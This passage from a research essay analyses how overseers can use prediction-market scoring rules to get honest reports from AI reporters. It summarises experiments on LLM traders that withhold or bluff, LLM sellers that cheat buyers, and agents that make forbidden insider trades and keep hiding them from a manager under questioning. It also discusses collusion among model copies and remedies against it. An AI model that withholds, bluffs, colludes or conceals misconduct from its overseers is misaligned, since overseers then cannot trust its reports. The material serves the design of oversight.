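In the easy structure, the first trader had a strong incentive to withhold. If everyone reports honestly from an opening estimate of 0.5, the first trader expects to earn 0.189 bits, the second 0.311 and the third 0.5. A first trader with two turns could instead leave the estimate unchanged and let the others report. Half the time, the others' facts would conflict and the estimate would return to 0.5. The first trader could then settle the question by reporting the remaining fact, earning a full bit. Waiting therefore earns 0.5 bits on average, more than twice as much as reporting honestly at the start.

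In the medium and hard structures, the probability that all three facts are true is only 0.125, so every opening price is too high. A first trader who wanted to hide its fact would still correct this error by lowering the price to 0.125. From there, it would earn 0.138 bits on average by reporting honestly and 0.25 by waiting for the others.

These calculations assume that the other two traders are honest and treat silence as uninformative. They do not show that waiting is the only equilibrium. The theorems on independent signals do not strictly settle the matter either, because they require each reporter's signal to affect the correct estimate whatever the others have seen. The easy structure fails this condition because the third fact is irrelevant once the other two agree. The medium and hard structures also fail it because, as in the two-coin game, one false fact makes the others irrelevant.

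These theorems do not cover the very hard structure, because its signals overlap. Any two traders share one fact and together know all three. Each trader's information therefore becomes much more valuable once one of the other two has disclosed everything, and worthless once both have.

The three-round markets serve as a control. Each trader has only one turn, so no trader can profit later from hiding information. If the models conceal information for strategic reasons, they should conceal less in these markets than in the longer ones.

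### How close did they get to the truth?

The table gives the share of markets that ended within 0.1 of the correct answer, within 0.1 of 0.5, or more than 0.9 away from the correct answer. The rest ended in between. The first number in each cell is for the first January wave and the second is for April.

| Structure | Close to the truth | Near 0.5 | Confidently wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 68.5%, 80.6% | 3.9%, 0% | 5.8%, 0% |
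| Medium | 69.3%, 100% | 4.6%, 0% | 15.2%, 0% |
| Hard | 44.0%, 51.4% | 8.3%, 8.3% | 26.4%, 18.8% |
| Very hard | 18.7%, 16.7% | 37.6%, 66.0% | 30.3%, 10.4% |

The newer models did better in the first three structures, and all 144 of their markets in the medium structure reached the correct answer. In the very hard structure, they were no more likely to find the answer but much less likely to be confident in the wrong one, and two thirds of their markets ended near 0.5.

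An estimate of 0.5 in that structure looks like withholding, but the traders may simply have failed to see what they could infer. The correct reasoning goes as follows:

1. The first trader sees that B and C are true. The answer depends on A, so it honestly reports 0.5. This tells the others that B and C are not both false, because the first trader would then have reported 0.
2. The second trader sees that A and C are true and also reports 0.5. If C had been false, the second trader would have inferred that B was true and would have known the answer. The second 0.5 therefore reveals that C is true.
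3. The third trader sees that A and B are true. It now knows that C is true as well, so it should move the estimate to 0.

The third trader has to draw a conclusion from a price that did not move. Galanis based this structure on a well-known logic puzzle in which people work out the colour of their own hat from what others fail to say. The January models could describe the puzzle fairly accurately when Galanis asked them separately, but none seems to have recognised it in the market. People find such problems hard too, and most manage no more than two steps of this kind of reasoning.

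The design weakens all these figures because the facts within each structure were the same in every market. A team that always bought "yes" shares would have looked accurate in the easy and hard structures without reasoning about anyone's information. The weaker January teams seem to have done something like this, since they ended near 0.75 in both the hard and the very hard structures, even though the correct answers were opposite.

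Galanis records a mean logarithmic error of 7.5 bits at the end of the first-wave markets, mostly from a minority that ended almost certain of the wrong answer, but the traders' losses imply a mean of about 3.1 bits. Payments under a market scoring rule telescope, so the traders' total profit must equal the fall in this error between the opening price and the final one. The opening error averaged 1.1 bits, and the traders lost 2.0 bits per market. The rounding of prices very close to 0 or 1 probably explains the discrepancy. The largest recorded error is 49.8 bits, but three traders with £1,000 each could not have pushed it past about 45. The shares in the table do not depend on such tiny differences in price.

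### The strategic prompt changed nothing that Galanis could detect

Accuracy was about the same under the myopic and strategic prompts, and with and without public comments. Adding rounds did not improve it. The experiment could have missed a modest effect of the strategic prompt, because it could detect only changes in mean error larger than about 1.6 bits. The test was more sensitive in the very hard structure, where the typical market had plenty of room to improve, but it still found no effect.

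This result provides little evidence about withholding because it measures final accuracy, and a strategic trader that hides its fact on its first turn still reports honestly on its last. Galanis similarly notes that the prompt could have had no effect either because the models played as theory predicts or because they couldn't carry out a strategy at all.

Early prices would distinguish these explanations better. In the hard structure, a first trader hiding its fact should set the price to 0.125, while an honest one should set it to 0.25 if its fact is true and to 0 if it is false. One could also compare the price after the third round of a nine-round market with the final price of a three-round market. All three traders have had one turn by then, but only those in the longer market have a reason to wait.

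Galanis's closest evidence on withholding is a plot comparing average prices with the path that honest, myopic traders would produce. In the easy and medium structures, the more capable January teams followed that path closely, so their trades look mostly truthful even though waiting would have been more profitable. In the two harder structures, their prices drifted towards 0.5, which could reflect caution, confusion or withholding.

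### The third trader earned the most

Galanis also compared profits by position. The table shows these profits in bits, alongside what honest, myopic traders with correct beliefs would have earned in the same markets.

| Position | Honest benchmark | Actual average |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.13 (£9) | −0.83 (−£58) |
| Second | 0.20 (£14) | −1.44 (−£100) |
| Third | 0.75 (£52) | 0.28 (£20) |

The third trader would have earned the most even if everyone had been honest, and nobody chose to go third, so this result doesn't prove that waiting is profitable. That benchmark also depends on the particular facts that Galanis used. In the medium structure, for example, the third trader always holds the one false fact that settles the answer.

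The first two traders lost money on average because they moved the estimate too far or in the wrong direction. They would have earned zero by doing nothing, and an honest reporter with correct beliefs never expects to lose under a market scoring rule. The third trader could profit by correcting the first two traders' errors, without having planned anything.

More capable models did better in the January markets. Each additional point on a general index of model ability, which ranged from 7 to 46, was associated with about 0.20 bits more profit for the trader. Each additional point in the team's average ability was associated with about 0.16 bits less. Only Gemini 3 Flash made money on average. A capable reporter among weaker ones can therefore profit substantially from their honest mistakes, so an overseer should not treat high profits from late corrections as a sign of bluffing.

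### What the models left out of their comments

The evidence on concealment comes from what the traders wrote. Their private notes averaged 83.5 words and their public comments averaged 40, and the private note was longer in 94% of cases. Galanis calls this gap "information hoarding", but length is a crude measure of concealment. The prompt asked for reasoning in the private note and a justification in the public comment, so a model might put its calculations in the first and a short summary in the second without trying to hide anything.

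Galanis therefore also had Gemini 3 Flash classify each public comment by whether the trader truthfully revealed its signal, avoided disclosing it or stated the opposite. Gemini 3 Flash was also one of the trading models, so it sometimes judged comments written by copies of itself. The main analysis puts the three categories on a single scale from truth through withholding to lying. A shift along that scale could come from more withholding or more lying, which matter very differently to an overseer.

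The strategic prompt did not change ratings on this scale and widened the gap between notes and comments by less than one word. The summary that Galanis gave the models in the second wave raised the odds of a more concealing comment by a factor of 2.4 and widened the gap by about 15 words. That summary included the finding that public comments do not affect accuracy, so the models may have shared less simply because they had read that sharing made no difference.

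### Did they save their disclosures for the end?

Concealment fell noticeably in rounds 3, 6 and 9, and every market ended in one of those rounds. However, the traders don't seem to have been planning around their own last turns. In a nine-round market, the first trader's last turn is round 7 and the second trader's is round 8, but neither disclosed significantly more then. Concealment did fall in round 6, when every trader still had another turn.

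Galanis concludes that the models reacted to salient round numbers instead of reasoning backwards from their own last turns. Arranging the same estimates by trader suggests another explanation. For each turn in the nine-round markets, the table shows how much lower the odds of concealment were than in round 1.

| | First turn | Second turn | Last turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trader | baseline | 11% lower | 17% lower |
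| Second trader | 32% lower | 15% lower | 6% lower |
| Third trader | 48% lower | 46% lower | 38% lower |

The third trader traded in rounds 3, 6 and 9. It was the most open of the three from its first turn and became slightly less open afterwards. Galanis acknowledges that the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of the round number from that of the trader's position. Position seems the more natural explanation, because the prompt Galanis prints gives only the length of the current market and does not indicate that a nine-round market could end after round 6. The third trader may have had more to explain, particularly in the medium structure, where its fact decided the answer. In the mixed teams, the same model also always traded third.

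Under either explanation, a planner would not produce this pattern. The three-round markets are even stronger evidence against planning. At the same point in the order, traders in six-round and nine-round markets were no more likely to conceal their signals than traders in three-round markets (the estimated differences in the odds are under 4%, well within chance). A first trader in a three-round market has no later turn in which to benefit from concealment, yet it was about as likely to conceal its signal as one with two turns still to come.

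The last-turn test is weaker than it looks, because a trader on its last turn neither gains nor loses by making an informative comment. A perfectly rational trader could therefore stay quiet in its comments to the end, even though its final trade revealed everything it knew. This is another reason to look for withholding in the trades.

### What one market looked like

Galanis shows part of a six-round market in the easy structure, with the strategic prompt and an opening price of 0.5. The first trader knew that fact A was true and, in its private note, correctly put the probability of "yes" at 0.75. It then bought 534 shares, which moved the price to about 0.995. In the note, it described this price as "still below my true belief".

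Given its own belief, the trader should have expected to lose 0.93 bits on that purchase, while an honest move to 0.75 would have earned it 0.189 bits. In its public comment, the trader said only that the probability was well above the market price and did not mention fact A. This comment counts as withholding the signal under the standard Galanis gave the judge. But everyone could already tell from the trade that the first trader's news was good, although the trade made the news look much better than it was.

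The other two traders each bought 500 more shares and posted equally vague comments. On its next turn, the first trader still estimated the probability at 0.75 in its note and valued its shares at £400.50 on average. It could have sold them for almost £534, but it kept them. The prompt had asked it to think about how its trade affected others, and it did consider that its large purchase might have made the other traders overconfident, but it did not turn this thought into a profitable plan.

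### Stronger models may behave differently

These findings on concealment come only from the January models. Galanis assessed the April models by their prices and did not repeat the analysis of comments. Developers have released stronger models since then, so the results are weak evidence of what the best current systems would do.

The theory gives a reason to expect change. Waiting is profitable only for a trader that can work out how its silence will affect the next report and how to use the result later. The January models often failed at the simpler task of moving the price to their own belief. A model that masters this task gains more from planning, because its later corrections are right more often. In the April markets, accuracy improved sharply in the structures that need less reasoning about other traders, but not in the one that needs the most.

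Galanis describes a related experiment by Saxena and colleagues (2026) in which advanced language models trading in an asset market adapted to less sophisticated models and exploited them.

Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, found that a model can cheat readily when the gain is immediate. They had copies of GPT-5.1 play sellers and buyers. Each buyer had either a big or a small problem, and only the seller could tell which. An expensive treatment cured both problems, and a cheap one cured only the small problem. When the rules allowed cheating, sellers with no special instructions tried it throughout 16 rounds, for example by giving the cheap treatment and charging for the expensive one. Instructions to care about fairness or everyone's total benefit nearly eliminated cheating in single encounters.

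The standard economic model of self-interest predicts the sellers' dishonesty, but the markets departed from that model in other ways. The model also predicts that if buyers can see which treatment they received, sellers will compete by setting prices that earn them the same profit on both treatments, which shows that they have no reason to cheat. In the repeated markets, making the treatment visible worked no better than having no rules. Buyers looked at how high the prices were, not at what they implied about the sellers' incentives, so sellers who set equal-profit prices gained no extra trust.

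The buyers may be as important as the sellers for sequential elicitation. Bluffing is most profitable when later reporters take an earlier report at face value, and these buyers trusted sellers' statements in the same way. This comparison is an inference, because a seller profits from a false statement immediately, while a bluffing reporter first has to accept a loss. The January models' failure to plan ahead would protect an overseer from lies that require an initial loss, but not from lies that are profitable immediately.

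### Silence without a strategy

A reporter can also stay silent for reasons unrelated to its future pay. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* describes an example.

This 2026 study gave ten copies of GPT-5.2 private signals and let them trade with each other through an order book. In pilot runs, the copies told to tolerate little risk rarely traded and put most or all of their money into other investments, so the final experiment left them out. Their signals never affected the price, although the copies had no plan to use them later. An overseer that tells its reporters to be cautious could lose information in the same way.

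Trading rules can also prevent a reporter from expressing its belief. In the markets that Begin and colleagues ran, ten language models stated their predictions and a fixed formula turned these into bets. A model bet only if its confidence in its predicted answer exceeded that answer's current price. Suppose the price of "yes" is 0.8 and a model thinks "yes" is 70% likely. Under a market scoring rule, an honest report would lower the price to 0.7, but under this formula the model makes no bet and the price does not reflect its doubt. The models also could not choose when to use their information, so these markets cannot show whether they would have withheld it.

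Other models conceal information on purpose, but for reasons other than their score. In *When Agents Collude*, Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026) put seven open-weight models in charge of a simulated investment portfolio. The models received a secret tip about a coming merger and later had to explain their decision to a manager. No prompt told them to trade on the tip or to hide it. The researchers compared a single agent with teams of three, in which one agent gathered information, one recommended a strategy, and one made the decision and wrote the report.

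Single agents made the forbidden trade on the tip in 35.4% of runs, and teams did so in 68.2%. Single agents hid the trade in their report and kept hiding it under direct questioning in 31.0% of all runs, compared with 62.2% for teams. Teams concealed the trade about twice as often mainly because they made it more often. Among runs with the trade, single agents kept up the deception in about 88% and teams in about 91%.

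The models were hiding misconduct, not saving a signal for a later payment, so a scoring rule that made early disclosure profitable would not necessarily remove their motive. Training on general examples of honesty, none involving insider trading, cut the teams' rate of sustained deception from 62% to 30% in the same situation. Most of the improvement came from fewer forbidden trades, since the trained teams still hid most of the ones they made.

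None of these experiments trained models on the market's own payments. Galanis's traders were given their goal in a prompt and had at most three turns to pursue it. With reinforcement learning over thousands of markets, a model could learn that waiting earns more, even without reasoning about why it does. Galanis cites simulations by Dou and colleagues (2025) in which simpler trading programs learned something comparable. Trained by reinforcement learning, they colluded and made market prices less efficient.

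## How can an overseer remove the gain from waiting and lying?

A reporter gains by waiting or bluffing when it has another turn after others have spoken and the reward for that turn is large enough. An overseer can remove this gain by reducing the later reward, eliminating the later turn, hiding each reporter's reports from the others, or arranging for someone else to collect the reward first.

### Shrinking the pay for later reports

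Chen and colleagues propose a discounted market scoring rule. Alice and Bob take turns, and after each round, in which both report once, the overseer multiplies all further payments by a factor δ between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5, a move that would earn one bit in the first round earns half a bit in the second and an eighth of a bit in the fourth. (Their definition applies the factor after every report, but their derivation applies it after every pair, as the figures here do.)

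Suppose Alice has found that the login code is weak. In the three-report game, her last turn falls in the second round. Honesty still earns her 0.119 bits under discounting, because she earns all of it on her first turn. With δ = 0.5, silence earns her 0.073 bits instead of 0.147, and a bluff that Bob believes loses her 0.053 bits instead of earning 0.264. Small distortions are harder to deter. If Bob takes every report between 0.3 and 0.7 at face value, Alice gains by reporting slightly less than 0.7 unless δ is about 0.63 or lower.

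In the two-coin game, no discount makes it safe for Bob to trust Alice, because the infinite payment she can earn by correcting him is still infinite after a discount. But when signals are conditionally independent, truthful reporting remains the only equilibrium, because the discount reduces only the income that a dishonest reporter hopes to earn later. An overseer that doesn't know which kind of evidence its reporters hold can therefore use a discount without losing truthful reporting in the conditionally independent case.

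### How much can stay hidden?

A discount may still leave equilibria in which reporters bluff. What Chen and colleagues prove is a limit on how much information can remain unrevealed in any equilibrium when the signals are independent. The limit depends on the complementarity coefficient:

C = (Alice's expected pay if she speaks first + Bob's if he speaks first) / (their expected total if both are honest).

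The coefficient C is below 1 for complements and above 1 for substitutes. In the two-coin game, each reporter expects 0.311 bits from speaking first and the two together expect 0.811 bits, so C is 0.767. For the login and database code, C is 0.894.

Let D₀ be the information the overseer lacks at the start, measured as the expected relative entropy between the pooled answer and the opening estimate. For the two coins, this is the same 0.811 bits. Let D₂ be what it still lacks after two reports. The argument goes as follows:

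1. Alice can secure 0.311 bits by reporting honestly on her first turn and doing nothing afterwards.
2. Bob can also expect at least 0.311 bits. With independent signals, Alice leaves him least by staying silent, and he is then in the position of a first speaker.
3. Over the whole game, the two therefore expect at least C × D₀.
4. The first two reports earn D₀ − D₂ between them, and all later reports together earn at most δD₂.
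5. It follows that C × D₀ ≤ D₀ − D₂ + δD₂, or

D₂ ≤ D₀(1 − C) / (1 − δ).

If the overseer halves the reward each round, at most 0.377 of the coins' 0.811 bits remain unrevealed after two reports. With δ = 0.9, the bound after two reports is 1.89 bits, which is uninformative because it exceeds the total. In general, the bound is useful after one round only if δ is smaller than C.

For a longer game of k rounds, the same reasoning gives a bound with δᵏ in place of δ. With δ = 0.9, at most 0.290 bits remain after twenty reports. Chen and colleagues apply the argument repeatedly to the remaining information to show that it shrinks exponentially (Theorem 13). The coefficient can change as reports reveal more about each coin, but for this question it never falls below 0.764, so at most 0.105 bits remain after forty reports.

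The proof covers two reporters who alternate, and it excludes questions like the matching coins, for which C is zero. For those questions, the bound exceeds D₀, and the estimate can stay at 0.5 whatever the discount.

The main drawback is that late evidence earns little reward. If the reward halves each round, a test that finishes in the sixth round earns 1/32 of what it would have earned in the first, which may not justify the computing time. The penalty for lying also shrinks. A reporter that believes 0.6 and reports 0.8 loses 0.151 bits in the first round but only 0.005 in the sixth, so a reporter with a stake in the decision would wait until the end to lie to influence it.

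Some evidence suggests that discounts work on people. Chen and colleagues cite experiments by Axelrod and colleagues in which a form of discounting encouraged early trades in parimutuel markets, where the winners divide the pool of bets. For AI reporters, a developer could apply the discount during training by giving less weight to reward from later turns, though this is an inference. The per-step myopia that Hubinger's proposal requires is the extreme case, with a discount factor of zero.

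### One report each

A simpler remedy is to give each reporter a single turn. Its only report is also its last, so it does best by telling the truth, whatever kind of signal it has. This works if the overseer fixes the order in which the reporters speak.

Reporters who can choose when to use their single turn may still wait. With the login and database code, the second speaker earns 0.147 bits and the first 0.119, so Alice and Bob each want the other to go first. Neither has any reason to lie, but the overseer may hear nothing until just before the deadline. Combining the two remedies would help, since any discount factor below 0.81 makes going second worth less than going first.

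The same problem arises on websites where people answer each other's questions. Jain, Chen and Parkes (2014), in *Designing incentives for online question-and-answer forums*, model users who each hold a unique piece of information and decide when to post it. The asker closes the question once the combined answer is good enough. If the reward goes to the best answer and the pieces are substitutes, everyone responds in the first round. Chen and Waggoner explain the logic using an earlier version of the model, in which the asker draws the quality threshold at random and the answer that crosses it wins. A user's chance of winning is then proportional to how much their piece adds, so with complements users do best to wait as long as possible, even though nobody can post twice.

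A fixed order also has a drawback, because a reporter cannot respond to what it hears later. In the example of the program that may use a flawed library, Alice knows whether the program uses the library and Bob knows whether the library is flawed. If Bob speaks first, Alice can work out his finding from his report and give the pooled answer, but if Alice speaks first, the estimate does not reach the pooled answer. So the overseer has to choose the right order before it knows what anyone has found.

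### Sealed reports

The overseer can also collect all the reports before showing any of them. No report can then mislead another reporter, and no reporter gains by waiting to see what the others found. But the overseer has to combine the reports itself. That is easy for conditionally independent signals but impossible for the matching coins, because both reports are 0.5.

*Prediction Markets, Mechanism Design, and Cooperative Game Theory* (Conitzer, 2012) avoids this by having reporters submit their evidence instead of a probability. A program calculates the probability implied by any set of submissions and pays reporters according to a proper scoring rule. The table shows the expected payment in bits, to each reporter and to both together, under three of the payment schemes.

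| Payment scheme | Two scanners | Login and database code |
|---|---|---|
| Each reporter's evidence scored separately | 0.278 each, 0.556 in total | 0.119 each, 0.237 in total |
| Added value, averaged over all possible orders | 0.230 each, 0.461 in total | 0.133 each, 0.266 in total |
| Added value when everyone else's evidence is already known | 0.182 each, 0.365 in total | 0.147 each, 0.294 in total |

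Separate scoring rewards overlapping evidence more than once. The Shapley value, which averages over the orders, always gives a total reward equal to the value of the pooled evidence. Under the third scheme, which Conitzer calls the pivotal mechanism, a reporter that learns what the others submitted still does best by submitting its own evidence honestly, provided they were honest. Under the other two schemes, it would want to add their evidence to its own. The pivotal mechanism therefore suits AI reporters that might read each other's logs. However, two reporters with identical findings earn nothing under it, because neither adds anything to the other's evidence.

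All these schemes need a common prior and a model of everything a reporter might submit. Conitzer doubted that they were practical in this form and sketched an alternative with two groups of participants. Members of the first group disclose evidence in ordinary language, one at a time. After each disclosure, members of the second group, who are good at judging probabilities, update a shared estimate under a market scoring rule. The person who made the disclosure earns the change in score that follows. Language models could plausibly fill the second role, given how well Chu and Shen's model did when it saw the underlying facts. But the judges return after every disclosure, so any judge with private knowledge would again have a reason to hold it back. Both points are inferences, as Conitzer does not analyse the design's incentives.

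Even if the overseer combines the sealed reports perfectly, sealing them prevents reporters from building on each other's work. A reporter that learned of a weak login system from another's report might have known which database test to run next.

### Giving two reporters the same evidence

Withholding is profitable only while nobody else can reveal the finding first. Chen and colleagues note that if all traders have the same information, they race to use it. An overseer could create such a race by giving the same file to more than one reporter. No source gives the amount of overlap needed, so what follows is an inference from the three-report game.

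Suppose Carol has also inspected the login code and reports once, after Bob and before Alice's last turn. If Alice stays silent, Carol reveals the finding and Alice earns nothing later. If Alice bluffs, Carol corrects the error and collects the reward Alice expected. Alice therefore does best to report honestly at once.

The overseer can duplicate only some inspections, chosen at random. If Alice believes that someone like Carol exists with probability c, her expected reward on her last turn is multiplied by 1 − c, as it would be under a discount. A 19% chance is enough to make silence worse than honesty, and a 37% chance also removes the gain from small distortions. Unlike a discount, random duplication doesn't reduce the reward for late evidence that is new.

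The extra inspections still use computing time. When the threat works, Carol also earns nothing from the market, so the overseer would have to reward her some other way for inspecting carefully. Overlap protects only findings that reporters might have in common, so Alice can still withhold anything she knows nobody else has seen. When duplication is impractical, the overseer can sometimes get a similar effect by choosing a scoring rule that turns the signals into substitutes.

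### Limiting how far one report can move the estimate

Huang and Shoham don't let any report move the estimate by more than a fixed amount L. They designed this limit for a manipulator that the other traders don't suspect. With L = 0.1, a manipulator that wants to raise the estimate from 0.5 to 0.9 needs at least four turns, and other traders report between those turns.

The limit L also helps to identify which traders have not yet revealed their signals. A trader that moves the estimate by less than L has reached its true belief, which reveals its signal. A manipulator pretending to hold an extreme signal keeps moving the estimate by the full L. Huang and Shoham therefore suggest stopping as soon as all but one of the traders have revealed their signals, assuming that the last one is probably the manipulator.

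They simulated markets with two to four traders and 100 possible signals. Whatever the limit, stopping early gave a more accurate estimate on average than letting the market run, and in the best cases it cut the remaining error to about a tenth. In most settings with two traders and a small enough limit, the manipulator finished last more than 80% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The method worked less well when honest traders also tended to have high signals, because they then looked like manipulators. Very small limits made the market much slower and sometimes less accurate, since several moves could pass before an honest trader revealed anything.

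These simulations assume that honest traders are myopic. A limit could make withholding worse among reporters that plan ahead, though this is an inference. The limit forces the overseer to give everyone several turns, and the extra turns make waiting profitable.

### When the reporters act as one

Every remedy so far assumes that each reporter maximises its own reward. Copies of one model might instead maximise their combined reward, especially if developers trained them on a shared one. The research on such coalitions concerns human forecasters, so applying it to copies of a model is an inference.

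Payments under a market scoring rule telescope, so a coalition whose members report consecutively earns the score of its last estimate minus the score of the estimate in place before its first report. Its members therefore gain nothing by misleading each other, but they also have no reason to report early. The owners of the two scanners would normally compete to report first, but if they share their pay, they expect 0.461 bits whether they report in the first round or the last. This does no harm if the overseer waits for an announced deadline, but an overseer that acts earlier may find that the coalition has not yet updated the estimate. A discount restores the incentive to report early, because delay then reduces the coalition's total pay.

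Coordination between reporters can even help the overseer. With the matching coins, two selfish reporters would each wait for the other to signal, but a coalition would accept the small loss from signalling because it would then win the full bit.

The danger is greater when an outsider reports between two members of the same group. Suppose Carol is a copy of Alice that has read the same file, and the order is Alice, Bob, Carol. Each reports only once, but together Alice and Carol have the two turns that Alice had in the three-report game, so they have the same gains from silence and bluffing. Limiting each reporter to one report therefore no longer guarantees honesty, and Alice and Carol's overlapping evidence no longer makes them compete to report first. An overseer that relies on either remedy should treat copies of one model as a single reporter.

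Sealed reports have a different weakness, which is that forecasters can collude. Chun and Shachter (2012), in *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players*, prove that if an overseer scores forecasters separately on a yes-or-no question, any coalition whose members disagree can guarantee itself a higher total score than honest reports would earn. Suppose one scanner has raised an alarm and the other has not, so honest reports would be 0.8 and 0.2. If both owners report 0.5 instead, their combined logarithmic score is 0.644 bits higher whether or not the flaw exists, and the overseer sees matching reports even though the scanners disagreed. If both scanners raise an alarm and the owners share their readings, each can report 0.94. An overseer that treats these reports as independent will count each alarm twice and arrive at 0.996.

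Chun and Shachter show that a coalition can make the same profit under a market scoring rule if an outsider reports before each member and the outsiders' reports don't depend on the coalition's. They call these conditions rather strong, since traders normally react to earlier reports. They add that an intermediary, such as a web portal that submits forecasts for its users, could collect the profit without the forecasters knowing. A program that passes on reports from many AI systems would be in a similar position.

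They thought it unlikely that any payment rule could both reward honesty and rule out such profits. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free*, found one. In their example, three forecasters put the chance of rain at 40%, 50% and 90%. Under separate quadratic scores, they gain 0.14 points in total, rain or shine, by all reporting 60%. The new rule pays each of m forecasters

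own score − (m − 1)² × score of the others' average + α × probability the others' average gave to the true outcome,

where the scores are quadratic and α is a constant that is either negative or sufficiently large. No forecaster can affect the last two terms of its own pay, so honesty is still its best policy. For any coalition, the total now depends only on the average of its members' reports. Reporting 60% three times therefore earns the rain forecasters exactly what honesty would. Changing the average lowers the coalition's total under at least one outcome, so no guaranteed profit remains.

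A coalition might still find a change that it expects to be profitable, even if the profit isn't guaranteed, and Neyman and Roughgarden leave rules to prevent this to future work. With only two reporters, the simplest solution is to reward each with its own score minus the other's, as in Hudson's zero-sum scheme. Two copies that share their rewards would then have a combined reward of zero whatever they said, so they would gain nothing by colluding but would also have no reason to be accurate.

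### Which remedy for which problem?

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Cost or remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting later pay | Waiting and bluffing over many rounds | Weak pay for late evidence, and no help with a stuck estimate |
| One report each, in a fixed order | Waiting and bluffing by separate reporters | No chance to respond to later reports, and copies can regain the missing turn |
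| Sealed reports | Reporters misleading each other or waiting to see what others found | The overseer must combine the evidence, and nobody can build on it |
| Overlapping evidence | Withholding a finding that only one reporter would otherwise hold | Extra inspections, and no race between colluding copies |
| Limits on each change | An unsuspected manipulator that wants a high estimate | More turns, which may encourage waiting |
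| Neyman and Roughgarden's payment rule | Guaranteed profits from coordinating sealed reports | Coalitions may still expect to gain on average |
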